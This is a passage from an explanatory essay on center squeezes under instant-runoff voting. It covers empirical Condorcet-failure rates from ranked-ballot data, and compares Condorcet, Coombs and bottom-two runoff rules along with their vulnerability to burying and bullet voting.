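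The two squeezed candidates, Begich and Montroll, had 28.5 and 28.9 percent of first preferences when they were last of three. Both shares are between a quarter and a third. In a one-dimensional model with complete ballots, whether a centrist in that range survives depends on how evenly the two opponents split the remaining first preferences.

### Two likely squeezes and a cycle

McCune and Wilson identify two more elections from 2021 in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner: a multi-seat city council election in Moab, Utah, and the mayoral race in Hunters Hill, New South Wales. They say both are best understood as center squeezes.

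The label fits Moab only loosely. The IRV winner there came last under the Bucklin rule, which McCune and Wilson prove can't happen in a three-candidate election where every ballot is complete and single-peaked. Some of Moab's voters therefore left out rankings or didn't rank the candidates according to a shared left-right order.

The 2021 city council race in Minneapolis's ward 2 had no Condorcet winner for instant runoff to eliminate. The last three candidates were Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent, Yusra Arab, from Minnesota's Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist. Gordon came last with 2,800 votes, behind Worlobah with 2,879 and Arab with 3,236. Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. On the same ballots, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.

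*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune, 2021) called that race the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a second, the 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 votes.

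### How closely real ballots follow a line

The test used for Alaska and Burlington works for any race with three candidates left. It places each candidate in the middle in turn and selects the order in which the fewest voters rank the middle candidate last. Even if voters ranked the candidates at random, only about a third of the ballots would rank the middle candidate last and so fail to fit the order.

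The table shows the results of this test on ballots published by Graham-Squire and McCune or by McCune and Wilson. The third column shows what share of the ballots with a second choice don't fit the best order.

| Election | Best middle candidate | Don't fit | Middle candidate's first preferences | Outcome for that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Begich | 6% | 28.5% | Condorcet winner, eliminated |
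| Alaska Senate District E, 2022 | Giessel | 7% | 33.8% | Condorcet winner, elected |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Montroll | 13% | 28.9% | Condorcet winner, eliminated |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Melgar | 20% | 31.8% | Condorcet winner, elected |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | Goings | 22% | 26.9% | Not the Condorcet winner, eliminated |
| Minneapolis ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | 28% | 32.3% | No Condorcet winner, elected |

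The second race, for Alaska's Senate District E, narrowly avoided a center squeeze. In McCune and Wilson's figures, Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first preferences, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Giessel would have beaten either rival head to head, with 57 percent against Holland and 59 percent against Cacy. But with 133 fewer first preferences, she would have come last and been eliminated, and Alaska would have had two center squeezes in one year.

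In Pierce County, Washington, instant-runoff voting did not eliminate a Condorcet winner, though the first count looked like a center squeeze. Goings was last of three with 27 percent, and neither rival had a majority. In a one-dimensional model with complete ballots and Goings in the middle, he would be the Condorcet winner. But supporters of Bunney, the first-count leader, divided almost evenly between Goings and McCarthy for second place, so McCarthy beat Goings head-to-head, and then beat Bunney in the last round.

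In Minneapolis, the left-right line fits the ballots hardly better than random. All three candidates were well to the left by American standards, so their supporters may have chosen among them for other reasons.

Researchers published the ballots from these six races because each race showed some paradox or possible gain from strategic voting, so the races aren't a representative sample. Still, they show that real electorates range from nearly single-peaked to hardly single-peaked at all.

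### How often real elections fail

The largest collections of ballots come from the United States, Australia and Scotland. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* summarizes a study of about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, some 2,000 of them political. It reports that IRV and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time". Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, the companion data site, lists 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections. Related papers use slightly different selections, and the failures they identify give these rates:

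| Elections | Number | Identified Condorcet failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, no majority in the first count, 2004–2022 | 182 | 2 (Burlington, Alaska) | 1.1% |
| American, with or without a majority, to 2024 | 538 | at least 2 (Burlington, Alaska) | at least 0.4% |
| Australian | 325 | at least 1 (Hunters Hill) | at least 0.3% |

Graham-Squire and McCune compiled the first set and searched every race in it. The 1.1 percent rate excludes the Minneapolis race, which had no Condorcet winner. They estimate that at least 100 other American IRV races had a first-count majority, and including those would lower the rate to 0.7 percent or less.

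Todd and Volić compiled the second set, which includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Their data run through 2024, but the two failures they discuss are Burlington and Alaska. With Moab, there are at least three known American failures. If all three are among the 401 American elections in McCune and Wilson's data, the failure rate in those elections is at least 0.7 percent.

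Scottish ballots are harder to use because most of the country's council elections fill three or four seats by the single transferable vote. Researchers have to recount the ballots as if there were one seat. Parties also often run several candidates, which splits their first preferences, and a single-seat race would discourage this. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish elections, but a single-seat IRV count would not necessarily elect that candidate.

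McCune and Wilson recounted 1,128 Scottish elections and found four in which IRV elected the Borda loser. A Condorcet winner can't be the Borda loser under their scoring, so each of the four elections either had a Condorcet winner who lost or had no Condorcet winner. This indirect check misses failures such as Alaska's, where the IRV winner had a respectable Borda score, so it can't give an overall failure rate.

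### Majorities and close races

In simulations with three candidates on a line, the rate of Condorcet failure ranged from 5.5 percent to 43 percent. One possible reason for the difference between simulated and real elections is that in many real races one candidate has a majority of first preferences, which rules out a Condorcet failure.

Ballot data show that first-round majorities explain little of the gap between the model and real elections. In the model with three random candidates and evenly spread voters, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 19 percent of all elections and in 39 percent of those without a majority. In American elections without a majority, it failed in 2 of 181, or 1.1 percent. With so few failures the true rate is uncertain, but the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is only about 4 percent.

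A race can lack a majority winner without being a close three-way race. If three candidates get 49, 45 and 6 percent of first choices, the one with 6 percent is unlikely to be the Condorcet winner on real ballots. In a left-right model where every voter ranks all the candidates, a middle candidate with 6 percent would be the Condorcet winner, but real voters often rank nobody second, or rank the candidate from the opposite side second.

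If the supporters of two opposing candidates use their second preferences as Palin's and Peltola's supporters did in Alaska, a middle candidate who comes last can be the Condorcet winner only with at least 19 percent of first preferences, and only if neither opponent has more than about 44 percent. A center squeeze under these conditions therefore requires three strong candidates. With complete, single-peaked ballots, the middle candidate needs no minimum share, and an opponent can have almost 50 percent.

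Graham-Squire and McCune do not report a separate rate for close races among three strong candidates. Their overall rate of 1.1 percent is the closest available figure, but the rate in close races could be much higher. If only 20 of the 182 races were close, for example, two failures among them would be a rate of 10 percent. The published records include the necessary first-preference totals, so researchers could calculate the rate by defining a close race and counting the races that qualify.

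Instant-runoff voting eliminated the Condorcet winner in two of the five races in the table of fits that had one. That 40 percent does not show how often this happens in real elections, because the races were chosen because they were unusual.

### Missing rankings

Truncated ballots can hide a squeeze by erasing the centrist's majorities, as they did in the simulations based on survey data. They are common enough to matter. In 95 of the 182 American races, so many ballots had dropped out of the count that the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast. Limits on how many candidates voters may rank cause some of the truncation. Minneapolis, for example, allows only three rankings, and such limits prevented voters from ranking every candidate in 72 of the races.

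McCune and Wilson tested the effect by filling in the missing rankings. After reducing each race to three candidates, they gave voters who had ranked only one candidate the same mix of second choices as that candidate's other supporters. They then counted how often IRV elected the Borda loser. In a one-dimensional model with complete ballots, this happens only after a center squeeze. The table compares the results with their simulations.

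| Complete ballots | IRV elects the Borda loser |
|---|---|
| Simulation, one issue, one peak | 1.7% |
| Simulation, one issue, two equal clusters | 8.9% |
| Simulation, two issues, one peak on each | 0.3% |
| American elections, filled in | 0.2% (1 of 401) |
| Australian elections, filled in | 0.3% (1 of 325) |
| Scottish elections, one candidate per party, filled in | 1.4% (16 of 1,128) |

Even with complete ballots, instant-runoff voting eliminates the Condorcet winner far less often in the American and Australian elections than in left-right models. Missing rankings therefore can't fully explain the gap, unless voters who ranked only one candidate had very different second choices from everyone else.

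McCune and Wilson reduced the larger fields by running the IRV count until three candidates remained, so their test would miss a Condorcet winner who finished fourth or lower. Graham-Squire and McCune searched the full ballots and would have found such a case.

### More than one line

The American and Australian rates match the simulation with two issues and one peak on each. This suggests that real voters care about more than their position on a single line, as the German ratings of politicians also indicated.

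On the filled-in ballots, the IRV winner also had the most last-place rankings in 11 of the 401 American elections and 19 of the 325 Australian ones, which can't happen when voters and candidates lie on a line. The two-issue simulation isn't an accurate model of these electorates either, because it produced this outcome only 1.3 percent of the time, less than half the American rate and less than a quarter of the Australian one.

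Where the elections took place may also matter. New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland supplied 120 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 races. The New York races were party primaries, and Democrats dominate the other three cities. Neighborhood, ethnicity and personal reputation may affect rankings more than ideology does when most candidates come from the same side of national politics.

Both confirmed failures in the set came from races between candidates of different parties with a recognizable left, center and right. One was among the 13 Alaska races in the set of 182, and the other was one of two races from Burlington. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they are a reason not to apply the overall 1.1 percent failure rate to statewide partisan elections.

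### What ballots leave out

Ranked ballots don't show how far apart the candidates were on the left-right spectrum, and that distance had the largest effect on failure rates in the simulations. Parties and primaries may keep real candidates far enough apart to make center squeezes less common, but testing this would require separate evidence of the candidates' positions, such as voting records or surveys.

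Ballots also contain no information about people who chose not to run, such as the centrists who stay out of the race in the model by Dellis and colleagues. Alaska's special election would have had a fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, but he withdrew beforehand. The ballots can't show how he would have done or whether the voting rule affected his decision.

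## Rules that keep the centrist, and the dispute over using them

The ranked ballots show that majorities preferred Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington to each of their rivals. IRV leaves some of this information unused, but officials could count the same ballots under other rules that use it.

### One squeezed profile, four counts

In *Condorcet Voting* (2025), the law professor Foley and the economist Maskin give an example of three candidates on a line, with Blue on the left, Purple in the center and Red on the right. They want a rule that elects Purple.

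| | 45% of voters | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 2nd | Purple | Red | Purple |
| 3rd | Blue | Blue | Red |

Purple is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first preferences. Four rules count these ballots as follows:

| Rule | First candidate out | Deciding contests | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | Purple, with 25% of first preferences | Red beats Blue 70–30 | Red |
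| Bottom-two runoff | Blue, who loses to Purple 30–70 | Purple beats Red 55–45 | Purple |
| Coombs | Blue, last on 70% of ballots | Purple beats Red 55–45 | Purple |
| Condorcet | nobody | Purple beats Red 55–45 and Blue 70–30 | Purple |

A Condorcet rule compares every pair of candidates and elects the one who beats each of the others. Such a candidate may not exist, so the rule also needs a completion method, such as minimax.

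Bottom-two runoff changes one step of the IRV count. Each round compares the two candidates with the fewest votes head-to-head on all the ballots and eliminates the loser. Bristow-Johnson, who credits the idea to Rob LeGrand, offers model legislation for it as a small repair to IRV. In Burlington, Montroll and Kiss were the bottom two of the last three candidates, so the rule would have eliminated Kiss and made Montroll mayor.

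Under this rule, a candidate can be eliminated only by losing a pairwise contest. A Condorcet winner never loses one, so it always wins the election. This holds even if the candidates and voters don't fit on a left-right line or some ballots are incomplete. The rule also produces a winner when there is no Condorcet winner. On the Minneapolis ward 2 ballots, for example, Gordon would have eliminated Worlobah, the actual winner, and then lost to Arab.

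### Why the Coombs rule works on a line

The Coombs rule makes no pairwise comparisons until two candidates remain. Grofman and Feld proved that it still elects the Condorcet winner, for any number of candidates, whenever preferences are single-peaked and voters are sincere. They showed that no round can eliminate that candidate.

With single-peaked preferences, only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice. If the Condorcet winner still has rivals on both sides, no voter ranks that candidate last, so a rule that eliminates the candidate with the most last places removes someone else.

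Now suppose all the remaining rivals stand to the right of the Condorcet winner. As shown earlier, an outermost Condorcet winner has a majority of first preferences. Those voters like a rival less the further right that candidate stands, so they all rank the rightmost candidate last, and that candidate is eliminated. The same reasoning applies if the rivals all stand to the left. Eventually two candidates remain, and the Condorcet winner beats the other.

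Grofman and Feld warn that the result fails in two dimensions, where the Coombs rule can eliminate a Condorcet winner who also leads in first preferences. The following ballots are an example. If three candidates stand at the corners of a triangle, voters who rank them by distance can have any of the six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 23 |
| A, C, B | 23 |
| B, A, C | 7 |
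| C, A, B | 7 |
| B, C, A | 20 |
| C, B, A | 20 |

A has 46 first preferences and beats both B and C by 53 to 47. IRV elects A, but the Coombs rule removes A in the first round because 40 voters rank A last, compared with 30 each for B and C.

The advantage also reverses if voters like the middle option least. Grofman and Feld give the example of American hawks late in the Vietnam War who wanted all-out war but preferred withdrawal to continuing a limited war. They think such preferences are much rarer than single-peaked ones.

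They also cite a 1984 study by Chamberlin and two colleagues that recounted the ballots from five American Psychological Association elections, each under two methods of filling in missing rankings. The Coombs rule chose the Condorcet winner in all ten counts. IRV failed to choose that winner in two counts, and plurality failed in five.

The Coombs rule is hard to apply to short ballots, because a voter who ranks only one candidate does not show which of the others is last. Among Alaska ballots with a second choice, Palin was last on 62,874, Peltola on 61,102 and Begich on 8,297. If the last places on ballots that ranked only one candidate were split evenly between the other two, Palin would still be eliminated first, and Begich would then beat Peltola.

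### The majority's claim

The main argument for electing Purple is majority rule, since 55 percent of voters prefer Purple to Red. Foley and Maskin also argue from a case in which Blue's supporters move Blue to the bottom of their ballots, leaving Purple first and Red second. Purple would then have 55 percent of first preferences and would obviously deserve to win. No voter would have changed their mind about Purple and Red, so if the choice between those two should depend only on how voters compare them, Purple should win the original election too.

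Bristow-Johnson presents the same complaint as one about equal votes. In Burlington, more voters preferred Montroll to Kiss than the reverse, yet Kiss won, so each vote in the smaller group effectively counted for more. Bristow-Johnson also sees a practical advantage in Condorcet methods, because each precinct can publish pairwise totals that anyone can add up, whereas an IRV count has to bring all the ballot data together in one place.

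Defenders of IRV can reply that the choice of rule hardly matters, since IRV has elected the Condorcet winner in about 99 percent of real elections. Foley and Maskin answer that those ballots omit centrists who never ran. Their example is a guess about Ohio's 2022 Senate race, in which the Republican incumbent, Rob Portman, did not seek re-election. They suppose that if he had run as an independent, JD Vance would have had 46 percent of first preferences, the Democrat Tim Ryan 38 and Portman 16. IRV would have eliminated Portman first, and Vance would have beaten Ryan 55–45. But on the same rankings, Portman would have beaten Vance 54–46 and Ryan 62–38 (Foley and Maskin print 60–40 for the contest with Ryan). Because the rankings are invented, the example shows how a low failure rate could hide a squeeze, but not how often one happens.

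General comparisons of voting rules don't settle the dispute either. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues ranked plurality and IRV lowest on every measure and found little difference among Condorcet rules. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *New Report and Interactive Website*, which announces the study of about 4,000 real elections, lists both IRV and Condorcet methods as the best performers.

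### Firm support and broad support

FairVote, the main American group promoting IRV, has long argued that a Condorcet winner may have little real support. Robert Richie, then its leader, told Grofman and Feld that such a candidate could be "wishy-washy" and have few first preferences. In a FairVote article, *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, Slatky imagines a liberal and a conservative with 40 to 50 percent each and a moderate with 10 to 15. The moderate is the Condorcet winner unless one of the others has a majority, but may only be the candidate voters dislike least.

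Ranked ballots can't measure how much voters like a candidate, though, and first preferences are a poor substitute because, as shown earlier, they depend heavily on where neighboring candidates stand in a left-right model. Bristow-Johnson would also object that a lukewarm voter's preference should count as much as an enthusiast's.

Slatky's example also assumes that nearly everyone ranks the moderate second. If second preferences were distributed as they were in Alaska, a middle candidate would need about 19 percent of first preferences to be the Condorcet winner, and Slatky's moderate would have too few.

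*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, by four authors, two of whom worked at FairVote, turns the idea of firm support into a formal criterion. The criterion compares two candidates after excluding voters who prefer a third, if the third finishes above the lower of the two in the IRV order. Comparing Peltola with Begich therefore excludes everyone who ranked Palin first. Peltola leads on the remaining ballots, although Begich leads when all ballots are counted.

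The justification is freedom of association. On this view, Democrats should not decide which Republican is stronger, just as they don't vote in a Republican caucus, and Palin's supporters should not choose for voters who oppose Trump. The paper also notes that Begich's voters were the most willing to support someone else, with 79 percent ranking a second candidate, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's voters and 64 percent of Palin's.

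The paper proves that only IRV satisfies this criterion, so the criterion adds little to the case for IRV unless the argument from association is convincing in itself. That argument fits a party primary better than an election for an office that represents everyone. It also excludes 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and explicitly chose Begich over Peltola.

Slatky also objects that a moderate should not always win, because voters sometimes want a leader such as Franklin Roosevelt or Ronald Reagan who will move the center. A Condorcet rule can still elect such a leader, because any candidate with a majority of first preferences is the Condorcet winner, and both men won majorities of the popular vote. The rule favors the center of the electorate that is voting, which may be well to the left or right of the national center.

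*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* raises a different worry, that if every candidate moved to the median, voters could hardly tell them apart, a Condorcet winner would be less likely to exist, and a third candidate might see no reason to run. Foley and Maskin instead expect more centrists to enter. Slatky notes that no government uses a Condorcet method, so there is no record of how candidates would respond.

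### A winner in last place

*Candidate Moderation* warns that if a Condorcet rule elected a squeezed centrist, the public might think the office had gone to the candidate with the fewest votes. Slatky thinks a Montroll victory in Burlington would have caused a louder outcry than Kiss's victory did. Montroll had only 22 percent of first preferences, and voters would have had to accept a winner who missed the top two.

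However, the legitimacy of Kiss's victory was also disputed, acrimoniously by Bristow-Johnson's account, and Burlington repealed IRV within a year. Nobody knows whether the city would have accepted a different winner more readily.

Foley and Maskin propose a ballot on which voters compare candidates two at a time, without naming a first choice. An open primary would send three candidates to the general election, where voters would answer three questions: Ryan or Portman, Ryan or Vance, Portman or Vance. On election night the public would see three ordinary two-candidate results, and the Condorcet winner would be the candidate who won two of them. This works best with a short list, since four candidates would need six questions and five would need ten. Foley and Maskin list public acceptance among the questions research has not answered.

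### When a second choice hurts the first

Under IRV, adding a second choice to a ballot can never hurt the voter's first choice, because the second isn't counted until the first is eliminated. The voting theorist Douglas Woodall named this guarantee "later-no-harm", and no Condorcet rule can satisfy it.

Bottom-two runoff breaks the guarantee on Foley and Maskin's ballots, because Red's supporters all rank Purple second and so cause Red to lose. Their second choices keep Purple from losing to Blue in the first round. If they had all ranked only Red, Blue would have beaten Purple 30–25, Purple would have been eliminated, and Red would have won.

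This move fails under minimax here, although every Condorcet rule is vulnerable to it in some elections. With those short ballots, Purple beats Red, Red beats Blue and Blue beats Purple, but Purple still wins because its only defeat, by five points, is the smallest of the three.

Losing later-no-harm could lead more voters to rank only one candidate, which would deprive a Condorcet rule of the information it needs. But IRV satisfies later-no-harm only by ignoring the second choices of everyone whose favorite is still in the count, which is also how it eliminates a centrist. Ranking a favorite first can also backfire under IRV, as it did in Burlington. Blue's supporters, for example, get Red, their last choice, but if voters making up 3 of Blue's 30 points had ranked Purple first, Blue would have been eliminated and Purple would have won.

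### Burying the centrist

Voters can do more damage by "burying" a rival, which means insincerely ranking that candidate last. Red's supporters prefer Purple to Blue, but could put Blue second to stop Purple. They make up 45 percent of the electorate, and the table shows how many of them, as a percentage of the whole electorate, would have to do this for Red to win.

| Rule | Share that must bury Purple |
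|---|---|
| Borda | more than 10% |
| Bottom-two runoff | more than 20% |
| Minimax | more than 25% |
| Coombs | more than 35% |

Burying has no effect under IRV in this election, and Red wins without it. Grofman and Feld concede that the Coombs rule probably invites more strategic voting than IRV, because lowering the most threatening rival is a natural tactic. Here, though, burying would work under Coombs only if most of Red's supporters did it.

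CIVS, an online voting service, suggests in its documentation two options for groups worried about burying: bottom-two runoff, or a rule that elects the IRV winner when there is no Condorcet winner. This advice is less useful in a center squeeze, because the centrist has the fewest first preferences. Once burying has overturned the centrist's pairwise wins, a runoff-based count eliminates the centrist.

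For elections with no Condorcet winner, Foley and Maskin recommend a completion method designed to resist burying. It gives each candidate a "diversity score", the number of different rankings that put the candidate first and are each cast by at least 5 percent of voters. The method eliminates the candidate with the lowest score, breaking ties against the candidate with fewer first preferences. A centrist should score well because some of the centrist's supporters lean left and others lean right.

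This would have worked in Alaska. Foley and Maskin suppose that about half of the Peltola voters who ranked Begich second buried him instead. Palin would then beat Begich, Begich would beat Peltola, and Peltola would beat Palin. Begich and Peltola would each have a diversity score of 3 and Palin would have 2, so Palin would be eliminated and Begich would beat Peltola.

However, the method fails on Foley and Maskin's own opening example, where all of Purple's supporters rank Red second, so Purple's score is 1, the same as Blue's. If more than 20 percent of voters buried Purple, the tie-break would remove Purple and Red would win. The protection depends on the centrist having enough supporters who lean each way.

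Burying also requires coordination, and opponents can respond. If 21 percent of voters buried Purple under bottom-two runoff, 2 percent who had planned to rank Blue first could restore Purple's majority by ranking Purple first. On the Alaska ballots, 18,800 Peltola voters would have been enough to elect Peltola under bottom-two runoff by burying Begich. Under minimax, the tactic can backfire. With each defeat measured by its margin, 21,420 Peltola voters burying Begich would have elected Palin, whom they had only pretended to prefer to Begich. With each defeat measured by the winner's votes, electing Peltola would have taken 24,242. Few campaigns could plan for such thresholds, but one might try if polls were accurate and supporters disciplined.

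### More bullet votes in Alaska

Asking supporters to rank only one candidate, known as bullet voting, is simpler. *Candidate Moderation* considers what Palin and Peltola might have done in August 2022 if Alaska had used a Condorcet rule and polls had shown Begich ahead. They could have moved toward his position, or told supporters to bury him or cast bullet votes.

Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes in their pairwise contest, and 34,049 of his votes came from people who ranked Palin first and him second. If 8,409 of those people, about a quarter, had ranked only Palin, Begich would have had 79,450 votes to Peltola's 79,451. Peltola already beat Palin pairwise, so Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast. *Candidate Moderation* rounds the 8,409 voters to about 8,500.

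These voters would have helped elect the candidate they liked least. Palin would have gained nothing, because she would still have lost to Peltola if her supporters had cast bullet votes. *Candidate Moderation* suggests she might still have taken the risk, since she had no chance while Begich was the Condorcet winner.

Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and 36 percent did so. But 31 percent of Peltola's supporters also ranked only one candidate, so the appeal may have had little effect. A Condorcet rule would give candidates more reason to make such appeals, and nobody knows how many voters would follow them.

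Parsons and Hutchinson argued in a 2025 law review article, which *Candidate Moderation* cites, that a Condorcet rule finds the Condorcet winner on the ballots, who may differ from the "true" one if voters rank insincerely or leave candidates out. In the same scenario, for example, 8,409 more bullet votes would have made the rule elect Peltola, even though a majority might still have preferred Begich. The survey-based simulations also support this argument, since in some states the average distance between the Condorcet winner and the median voter almost doubled under the most realistic model of voter behavior.

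This is a good reason to doubt that a Condorcet rule would always elect the centrist, but a weaker reason to prefer IRV, which eliminated Begich on the actual ballots and would still have eliminated him with the extra bullet votes. Foley and Maskin also report that in all 100 state and federal IRV races in Maine and Alaska with at least three candidates, the ballots were close enough to single-peaked to have a Condorcet winner. But those voters were filling in ballots for IRV, so they had no reason to fear that a second choice would hurt their first.
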